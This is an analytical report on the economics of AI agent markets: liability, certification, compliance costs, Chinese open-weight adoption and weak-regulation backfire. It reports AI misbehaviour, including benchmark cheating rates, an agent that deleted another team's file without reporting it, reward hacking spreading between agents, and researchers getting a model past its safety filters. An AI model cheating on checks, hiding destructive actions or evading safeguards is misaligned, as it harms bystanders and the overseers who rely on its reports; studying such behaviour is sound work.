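The bank switches to R's agent once it bears more than half the damage, because R's agent costs 2 more and prevents an average of 4 in damage. If each failure did damage of 1,000, the bank would need to bear only 5% of it to prefer R's agent. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so in a large enough disaster, the share it actually bears could be tiny.

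Catalini and colleagues consider this the central market failure of an economy full of agents. AI keeps making work cheaper to do, but people still need time to check it. A firm that deploys unchecked agents gets the savings at once, while much of the risk falls on others or shows up later. They therefore want liability rules that make firms that deploy agents bear the expected cost of the harm. In the example, such a rule would raise the bank's share above half.

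Liability that falls only on regulated developers can send more business to unregulated ones. If every seller had to pay for the damage its agent caused, R's costs would be 11 and U's would be 13, so R could undercut U without any certificate. But if courts could make R pay and couldn't reach U, R's costs would rise to 11 while U's stayed at 8, and R's disadvantage would grow from 2 to 3.

Making the bank liable avoids that trap, as long as courts can reach the bank. The bank then has to pay for U's mistakes wherever U is, so it has a reason to hire R. It also needs a way to recognise the safer agent, so this kind of liability works best with certificates.

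Catalini and colleagues would back their proposal with compulsory insurance or capital requirements, but they accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider damage from very advanced systems. Insurers would also need standard incident reports and auditable records before they could set prices. Agents that hire other agents with little human involvement would rely on AI to check AI, which the economists warn against because the two may share the same blind spots.

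The economists also think strict liability could help a country's firms by giving the country a reputation for trustworthy agents. This depends on customers being able to tell which agents are more trustworthy and caring enough to pay extra for them.

### What buyers can learn about agents today

Staufer and colleagues give the best picture of how little a buyer can find out about an agent's safety. They looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found documented testing by outsiders for only three.

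American companies made 21 of the agents, Chinese companies made five, and companies in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands made the other four. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, and only one had documented compliance standards, such as information-security certificates. Staufer and colleagues caution that the Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly, so the missing documents don't establish that these developers are unregulated. Two native Chinese speakers helped them look for documents published only in Mandarin, which makes it less likely that they missed documents because of language.

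Poor documentation was common outside China too. At least half of the ten agents with no published safety framework came from other countries. Business platforms, many of them American, had more gaps than consumer chatbots. The researchers found all eight kinds of safety information for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one kind each for the products of Moonshot AI and Manus.

The index covers what developers publish, and its compilers did not test the agents. A careful developer that publishes little would look the same as a careless one. This weakens the index as a measure of safety, but buyers have the same difficulty telling the two apart. The index also covers only widely used, general-purpose products. Developers of the small specialist agents that would fill an agent-to-agent market may well publish less.

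Nearly all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. U's agent could therefore run on R's model and benefit from the safety training that R paid for. This helps the bank only partly, because many of an agent's mistakes depend on how its developer set up its planning, memory and tools. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Experience is not a reliable guide either. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly assigned each participant at random, with equal odds, to either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

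The stronger model, Opus, got better deals. Opus agents sold items for $3.64 more on average than Haiku agents got for the same items, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

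The participants were volunteers from a single company, and they failed to notice weak bargaining, which is different from poor safety. Nobody was selling the agents' services, so the experiment couldn't show good agents leaving the market. It does support the assumption behind adverse selection that people can receive worse service from an agent without realising it. Rare failures should be even harder to spot. If U's agent fails 5% of the time, more than a third of buyers will see no failure in their first 20 tasks.

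### How much agents differ

Independent testing can reveal differences that buyers miss. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking (cheating to pass a check or reach a goal). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the company tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

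| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers are American, and the 8.0% and 62.8% figures are both for Google models, so differences between countries' laws can't explain gaps like these. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA, but so was one from the American company Nvidia, and the two worst models were closed. A bank that chose helpers by their developer's country would learn little about how often they cheat.

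The spread within Google also suggests that a certificate should cover a particular model or agent, not everything its developer sells. It would also have to expire, since a new release can behave quite differently from the last one. Tomašev and colleagues recommend retesting agents periodically.

One of Gray Swan's cases closely resembles the problem of damage to outsiders. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This freed the space for whoever assigned the task but harmed the other team.

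These rates don't translate directly into the failure rates in the example, because cheating in a test may do no damage and an honest agent can still make expensive mistakes. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this limits how closely outsiders can examine the tests.

Buying a more capable model doesn't solve the problem of cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the British institute's capability evaluations. The institute found no link between a model's capability and how readily it cheated, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, and AISI's researchers suspect that training methods are responsible. If they are right, developers can reduce cheating, and those that make the effort deserve a way to prove it. When users challenged the models about breaking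 rules, fewer than half said it was wrong, so asking an agent is no substitute for testing it.

### Can an uncertified agent make a certified one worse?

Recent experiments cast doubt on the example's assumption that R's agent fails 1% of the time whatever U's agent does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

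Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The habit also carried over to new problems. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

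This matters for certification because Vaid found the effect in agents that rarely cheat when they work alone. A tester who examines R's agent alone might honestly certify a failure rate of 1%, but the agent might then fail more often alongside U's. In the example, R's agent loses its advantage if its failure rate reaches 3%, because its total cost is then 13, the same as U's. U would be raising costs for R's customers even when they had avoided hiring U.

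The danger depends on how the market works. Vaid's agents worked as teammates with a shared record, whereas competing sellers would normally hide their work from one another. The closest match to Vaid's setup is a long project in which a certified agent takes over files from an uncertified one. A certificate for that kind of work should include tests alongside uncertified agents.

### Evidence from agent marketplaces

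Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), by Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes a more controlled successor to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude about their tastes for about five minutes, and had an agent trade on their behalf. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did, so a buyer can't make up for a weak agent just by telling it to bargain harder.

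The agents traded well, but they often had too little information about what their owners wanted. After a short chat, an agent ranked pairs of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that this lack of information accounted for 85% of the gap between the 201 participants' results and the best results they could have had. A certificate of safe behaviour would not fix this. A buyer's agent that misjudges how much its owner cares about safety may hire U even when every label is accurate.

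In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the advantage of using a stronger model depended on what the market paid for. Claude agents traded contracts on future events, and another participant earned money for supplying evidence. When the market paid only for new evidence, people with the stronger Claude model earned 12.5 more per round than people with the weaker one. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the difference fell to 2.9, which was smaller than its margin of error. This part of the study covered only six simulated worlds and didn't test safety. By the same logic, though, a marketplace that pays as soon as a task appears complete gives R little reward for its checks. One that holds part of the payment until the buyer has examined the work would suit R better.

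Some marketplaces already do more than the protocols require. Chen and colleagues, citing Hitzig and colleagues, write that the first live agent marketplaces test agents and have rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals. A registration rule can let the bank identify the seller, and a test can act as a certificate if it covers safety as well as competence. A rule on failed deals can set who pays when a buyer doesn't get what it ordered. That rule would not have helped the team that lost its file in Gray Swan's test, because the agent did free up the space, as ordered.

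## What does compliance cost, and does avoiding it win customers?

In the bank example, safety checks and a certificate added 2 to the cost of each task R's agent did. Real developers seldom publish such a figure. A large developer can easily absorb fixed costs, such as documentation and audits, but may lose a lot from delay.

### Fixed costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk AI system would cost about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. High-risk systems perform critical functions in areas such as health care, employment and policing.

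The Commission drew on a study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute. The researchers split the requirements into tasks and estimated the working time for each. They also estimated that a company without a quality-management system (written procedures for testing, keeping records and correcting faults) would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it.

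The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. It applied the overhead to AI spending in general, although the requirements cover only high-risk systems, and the study's authors objected. All these estimates date from before legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the act, so they are a better guide to the cost of selling R's agents for high-risk uses than to the cost of selling its model.

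These are small sums for a leading developer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that American companies spent roughly $100 million training a model of the kind DeepSeek matched in early 2025. Even the highest estimate for a quality-management system is less than 0.5% of that. For a company with €10 million in annual revenue, the same system would cost 3.3% of revenue. The Center for Data Innovation put such a company's total compliance cost at up to €400,000, or 40% of its annual profit if its margin is 10%.

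American state laws avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. New York's RAISE Act will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If a developer just above the threshold hired 20 people for this work at $400,000 each, it would spend $8 million a year, or about 1.6% of its revenue. The staffing level is hypothetical, but the real one would have to be several times higher to change how the company competes. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

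### Running costs and refused business

Safety filters use computation every time a customer sends a request. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that filters designed mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model. A newer version, which Anthropic described in January 2026, added only about 1%. It screens every exchange with a check that uses very little computation and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more.

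A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would have paid $237 million for the old filters and would pay about $10 million for the new ones. These figures are based on Anthropic's own measurements, which don't cover the broader cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5. Research can apparently make a safety measure far cheaper, so an estimate of compliance costs can go out of date within a year.

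Staffing also adds to the cost. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

The cost of turning away business is harder to estimate. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes it harder for an attacker to get a dangerous one through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and another filter, added in June, blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so customers still get an answer, but those paying for the best model may not be happy with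 that.

Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the filters. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic chose most of these measures itself, so they are better evidence of the cost of careful work than of legal requirements.

### Delay

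The best-documented regulatory delay comes from China. Abiri reports that the developer Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment. After the authorities standardised the paperwork, most leading Chinese models cleared the assessment within weeks.

How much a delay costs depends on how long a new model stays ahead. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate this lead in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind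 on cyber* (October 2026).

Suppose R's new model would normally stay ahead of U's free one for three months. If testing delays the launch by a month, R loses a third of the time in which it can charge for having the best model. That loss could easily exceed the testers' wages. It is smaller if R can test while it prepares the launch in other ways, and larger if the model fails the test, as when OpenAI shelved a model in September.

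### Does the AI Act burden American firms?

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that it does. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank affiliated with the Center for Data Innovation. The act binds any provider whose AI reaches users in the EU, and most of the large providers are American. US chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic. Twelve developers have probably trained a model above the threshold for the act's strictest rules on general-purpose AI, and seven of them are American and one is European.

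Nagrath worries most about fines, because the act sets the maximum as a share of a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft's turnover was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year. A fine could therefore be very large compared with the revenue from the product that broke the rules. She argues that Chinese firms, which sell little in Europe, can spend the money they save on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

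Her evidence shows who will bear the costs, but she doesn't estimate how large they are. A company can avoid a fine by complying, so the maximum fine doesn't measure the cost of compliance, although fear of an unclear rule can still make a firm cautious. American firms bear most of the costs largely because they have most of the customers.

Her figures on Chinese firms count somewhat against the idea that avoiding the rules wins business. Chinese chatbots receive 0.03% of Europe's chatbot traffic. Among German companies that use AI, 2% rely on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen, while more than 76% rely on American models. A developer with hardly any European customers avoids the cost of European rules but also forgoes European revenue. These figures may not count Chinese models built into other companies' products, such as Cursor.

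Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, attacks the broader argument that a country should drop safety rules to stay ahead. He first disputes that a lead would last. On a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

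He also disputes that regulation slows companies down much. His evidence comes mostly from other industries:

- In Britain's "regulatory sandbox", where financial firms try out products under supervision, participants raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise any.
- American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, even as they approved more drugs.
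- A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation.

None of these examples settles the question for AI. Firms that win a place in a sandbox may have been better to begin with, and drugs that get a faster review must still be reviewed. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of growth, but they were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He concedes that badly designed rules can do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

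Abiri rightly cites ERNIE Bot's six-month delay as evidence that Chinese developers aren't free of regulation. But the delay also complicates his argument, because it shows that a new rule can hold up a product for longer than the best open-weight model now lags behind the best closed one.

Abiri has the stronger case on whether a lead lasts, and Raschka's estimate supports him with newer data. A government that gives up safety rules to gain a few months gets little for it. But R's managers can draw the opposite lesson from the same number, since losing one month would take away a third of a company's three-month lead. Safety rules can therefore seem a much heavier burden to the firm that has to follow them than to its country, particularly if the firm's competitors don't follow them.

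### How widely do people use Chinese open-weight models?

Chinese open-weight models are the closest thing to a real test of whether a developer outside the rules can win customers with what it saves on compliance. The test is imperfect because the models' developers follow Chinese rules at home, and some may also comply with foreign ones.

Much of the usage data comes from OpenRouter, an American marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one account. *State of AI* (2026), which studied OpenRouter traffic up to late 2025, found that Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens to nearly 30% in some weeks. In the week ending November 22, 2026, leading Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Seven Chinese developers accounted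 for 83% of tokens among open-weight models, according to *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技).

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 leading open models from Hugging Face, the main repository for them. Chinese models passed American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025.

| Measure | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens on OpenRouter | Lowest week, late 2024 | 1.2% |
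| All tokens on OpenRouter | Week to November 22, 2026 | About 53% |
| Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter | 2026 | 83% |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| New models that people adapted from open ones | February 2026 | 70% |

These shares overstate how many customers have switched. Agents use many tokens because they repeatedly send a model the same files and instructions. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for requests from accounts that people used directly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that agents sent 79% of all tokens by November, up from 19% a year earlier. They accounted for only 54% of paid spending. OpenRouter also suits developers who want to compare prices and switch models easily, while a large bank is more likely to sign a contract directly with R.

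Download counts can overstate or understate a model's use. Automated systems inflate the count for small models by downloading the same one repeatedly, while a cloud company can download a large model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but find that the other measures show the same trend.

### Is it price, openness, capability or saved compliance cost?

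Price clearly matters to customers. Park, drawing on a CNBC investigation, reports in the news site Forkast that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that the American start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to save money, and that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese models to cut costs. On OpenRouter, the average price of a million paid tokens fell by 84% between January and November 2026. OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models.

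A low price per token can overstate the savings, though. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on OpenRouter data, notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 uses 16,000. A buyer paying a sixth as much per token would pay a little under half as much for the finished work.

Openness only partly explains the use of Chinese models, because American developers have released open models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers that used a single family of models, Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone for nearly half. The study concluded that researchers had moved towards Chinese models in particular, rather than towards open models in general.

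Capability fits the timing better. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on the same chatbot leaderboard in December 2024, more than half a year before Chinese models took the lead in downloads. Usage on OpenRouter also jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. People adopt large open models from American companies quickly too when the models are good. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for models of their size and age, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had far fewer than expected.

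Avoiding compliance costs saves developers too little to explain much of the 60% price gap. If a model's price follows the computation it needs, removing Anthropic's older, heavier filters would cut the price by about 19%, and removing the newer ones would cut it by about 1%. The fixed costs of compliance are smaller still once a large developer spreads them over millions of customers.

Avoiding compliance costs explains even less about downloads. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads, and six small Qwen3 models had as many monthly downloads as all the models of six other developers combined. Models this small are unlikely to reach the computation threshold for the AI Act's strictest general-purpose rules, so an American competitor with models of the same size would save just as much.

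U may still gain from skipping safety work in ways that don't affect its running costs. It can launch as soon as a model works, and its customers never have to deal with an overcautious filter. If the American allegations are right, distillation also saved several Chinese developers a lot of research, but that saving on development is separate from the cost of safety testing.

### When the US government restricted Anthropic's models

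In June 2026 the American government suddenly restricted one developer, Anthropic, and left its competitors largely free. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and the government learned of their report.

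On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off the two models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

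The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days, with the additional filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

The restriction shows how a rule can stop one supplier without removing the capability. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives agreed that the capability was a normal feature of any model that writes secure code.

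*Quantitative Analysis* uses weekly shares of OpenRouter's traffic to argue that Anthropic lost customers to Z.ai. The figures count the tokens that customers sent to each developer's models.

| Developer | Week of the order (June 9–15) | Two weeks later (June 23–29) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
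| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points after the week of the order. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a cheap and capable new coding model, on June 16. MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same period, although nobody had restricted it.

The daily figures point to the new model and not to the order. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after Fable disappeared, customers sent about 50 billion tokens to Z.ai's models. That was fewer than the 63 billion a day they had sent earlier in the month. On Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, the number rose to 262 billion. (These figures also show that Z.ai's share in the week of the order was a little over 1%, and not zero as in the weekly table.)

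Anthropic's traffic at the end of June was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable's launch, although traffic on the whole platform had grown by a third. Companies also had only three days to start using Fable and could go back to the Claude models they already had. An order that cut off all of Anthropic's models, or that lasted six months, might have driven away many more.

The longer trend toward Chinese models began well before June. They handled 4.5% of companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and at least 30% in every week from February 8, 2026, according to Park. The US Department of War announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, but that followed an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude, so it is not good evidence that customers left because of the order.

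Investors seem to have considered the damage temporary. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that lifting the order undid half to three-quarters of the harm in its worst-case scenarios for Anthropic's stock market launch. Anthropic went public in November and ended its first day of trading valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported.

The unpredictability of such orders may do more lasting harm. The technology analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that they could have a "chilling effect" on research and push foreign customers towards suppliers in their own countries. Toma (2026) writes in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that Austria reportedly urged the EU to attract Anthropic by offering legal stability. This somewhat supports Abiri's claim that companies prefer clear rules to sporadic enforcement. But Toma points out that a company that moved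 to Europe would still depend on American chips and cloud services.

### Do business buyers pay for assurance?

If customers will pay more for a developer that can prove its safety work, R can recover some of its compliance cost. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but received roughly half of what customers spent. Anthropic's customers therefore paid about seven times as much per token, on average, as other developers' customers. Fortune attributes this to the quality of Anthropic's models on demanding work. Safety may be part of the attraction, but the spending figures can't separate its effect from that of capability.

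Regulated industries offer a little more evidence. Anthropic has announced that the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services will build products with Claude for customers in finance, health care and the public sector, and will supply Claude to 50,000 of its own employees. A bank or hospital answers to its own regulator, so it has a reason to choose a supplier with good records. Most of the German companies that overwhelmingly use American models could have bought cheaper Chinese ones. They may trust the American suppliers more, or they may already have contracts with Microsoft and Google.

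A better test would compare two equally capable models at different prices, only one of which had an independent safety certificate. The closest evidence comes from the British sandbox, where approval by an outside body helped firms raise money. But that money came from investors, not customers, and they may have invested because they expected the firms to enter the market quickly.

Buyers also mean different things by assurance. R wants to be paid for making its model hard to misuse, which mostly protects people other than the buyer. Many business customers care more about who can see their data, so R's safety work can count against it when that work involves storing their requests. A bank worried mainly about its confidential documents might reasonably run U's model on its own computers, where U can't see the documents, instead of using a safer model from R that keeps the bank's requests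 for 30 days.

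## When do rules that bind only some developers reduce overall safety?

When a bank switches from a regulated developer's model to an unregulated developer's, the rule no longer covers the model it uses. If enough customers switch, a rule that makes the regulated developer's products safer could leave the public in more danger than no rule at all. Safety can also fall even if no customers switch, because a firm may do less safety work on a product once it knows that a rule will make another firm do it.

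### How many customers would have to leave?

Invented numbers can illustrate how much leakage it takes for a rule to backfire. Suppose R sells 80 units of AI services a year and U sells 20. Before the rule, the risk per unit, meaning the average damage a unit does, is 1.0 for R and 1.5 for U, so total risk is 80 + 30 = 110. The rule cuts R's risk to 0.4 per unit. If no customers switch to U, the total falls to 32 + 30 = 62.

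Each unit that moves from R to U replaces a risk of 0.4 with one of 1.5, which adds 1.1. If s units move, total risk is 62 + 1.1s, which exceeds the original 110 only when s is above about 44, or 55% of R's sales. If R lost a quarter of its sales, total risk would be 84, still well below its level before the rule.

In general, the rule backfires when

s > Q × (r0 − r1) / (rU − r1)

where Q is R's sales before the rule, r0 and r1 are R's risk per unit before and after it, and rU is U's risk per unit. The top of the fraction is what the public gains on each unit that stays with R. The bottom is the extra risk from each unit that leaves.

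| Situation | R's risk after the rule | U's risk | Sales R must lose before the rule backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 1.5 | 44 units (55%) |
| Stricter rule | 0.1 | 1.5 | 51 units (64%) |
| Weaker rule | 0.9 | 1.5 | 13 units (17%) |
| More dangerous U | 0.4 | 5.0 | 10 units (13%) |
| Safer U | 0.4 | 1.0 | The rule can't backfire |

If unregulated developers are no riskier than regulated developers were before the rule, overall risk won't exceed its earlier level even if all development moves to them. If they are riskier, a weak rule can raise overall risk after only a little development moves, because it makes the development that stays only slightly safer. But a weak rule should also cause less development to move, since it costs less to follow.

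Running costs alone would rarely drive away more than half of R's customers. If R's rule required filters like Anthropic's newer ones and R passed on the cost, its prices would rise by about 1%. A long launch delay, or a filter that keeps blocking legitimate work, would more plausibly make that many customers leave.

### Which customers leave?

The formula treats all customers as equally risky, but those who want to do what a safety rule prevents have the strongest reason to leave. Suppose 8 of R's 80 units go to fraudsters, who cause 50 of the 80 in damage. R's new filters cut the fraudsters' damage to 2 and leave the other customers' 30 unchanged, so R's total damage is 32, as before.

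If all eight units move to U and the fraudsters do as much damage there as they did with R, total risk returns to 110. If U's weaker safeguards let them do 50% more damage, the rule backfires once six units move. At that point R would have lost less than a tenth of its sales, so a regulator that watched only market shares would probably miss the problem.

Other departures do less harm than the formula implies, because some customers who leave R will buy less AI instead of switching to U. The equations Tsoy uses for competition between firms give a rough idea of how many will switch. With two sellers, U gains at most half of the sales that R loses when R's costs rise. Even if R lost all 80 units, U would gain at most 40, and total risk would be at most 60 × 1.5 = 90. But nine unregulated sellers offering nearly identical products would together gain about nine-tenths of R's lost sales. Buying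 less AI lowers the risk, but those customers also lose whatever benefit it gave them.

Risk also depends on how customers reach U's model. A regulated cloud company that hosts the model can restore filters and monitoring. If that cuts the risk to 0.8 per unit, all 80 of R's units could move to the hosted version and total risk would be 94, still below 110.

### Risks that depend on the least careful developer

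Adding up damage makes sense for fraud, but a weakest-link risk, such as help with making a weapon, depends on the riskiest model available. In the example, that is U's model, at 1.5 both before and after the rule. The rule therefore does not reduce this risk, even if R keeps every customer. Losing customers to U would not directly increase it either, because an attacker could already use U's model.

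The rule does help while U's model is too weak to help an attacker. R's model is then the only dangerous one, and the rule cuts its risk from 1.0 to 0.4. Leakage can undo this benefit by giving U the money to catch up.

Suppose that each unit brings in 1 a year, and that U must earn 100 to train a model good enough to help with a weapon. With 20 units, U needs five years. If 20 of R's units move to U, it needs only two and a half. The risk is then 0.4 for the first two and a half years and 1.5 for the next two and a half. That averages 0.95 over the five years, compared with 1.0 without the rule, so the rule barely lowers the risk. If more than 24 units move, the rule raises the average risk over those five years. For fraud, the same rule would raise the risk only if more than 44 units moved.

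This assumes that a lack of money limits U's progress. If investors or a government would pay for U's next model anyway, or if U can build that model faster by distilling R's, U's sales matter less.

### When one firm leaves the safety work to another

For many AI products, one firm trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms.

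The regulator announces its minimum levels, or floors, first. The general-purpose developer then builds a base model with safety level a. A specialist, such as a company that makes software for hospitals, takes the base model and raises its safety to a final level b. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms divide the revenue. Either firm can pull out, in which case neither earns anything. Their profits are:

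- General-purpose developer: k × v × b − c0 × a²
- Specialist: (1 − k) × v × b − c1 × (b − a)²

Here v is the revenue from each unit of final safety, k is the developer's share of that revenue, and c0 and c1 set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last.

Without a rule, the developer chooses a = kv/2c0, and the specialist adds (1 − k)v/2c1 whatever the developer does. The table sets v, c0 and c1 to 1, as in the paper's worked examples, and splits the revenue equally.

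| Rule | Base model's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Final product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Final product must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Base model must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Base model must reach 0.50 and final product 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

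A floor of 0.40 lowers the product's final safety by a fifth, from the 0.50 it would have reached without the rule. Before the rule, any safety work that the developer skipped was missing from the final product, and the developer lost revenue. Now the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.40 from wherever it starts. The developer therefore does no safety work, because this saves it 0.0625 and loses it only 0.05 in revenue. The specialist obeys the rule and does more safety work than before, but not enough to replace all the work the developer stopped doing.

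Laufer and colleagues describe the developer's behaviour as free-riding, and it fits the strict definition because the developer benefits from safety work that the specialist pays for. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the situation to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their own checks because every restaurant will do a final one.

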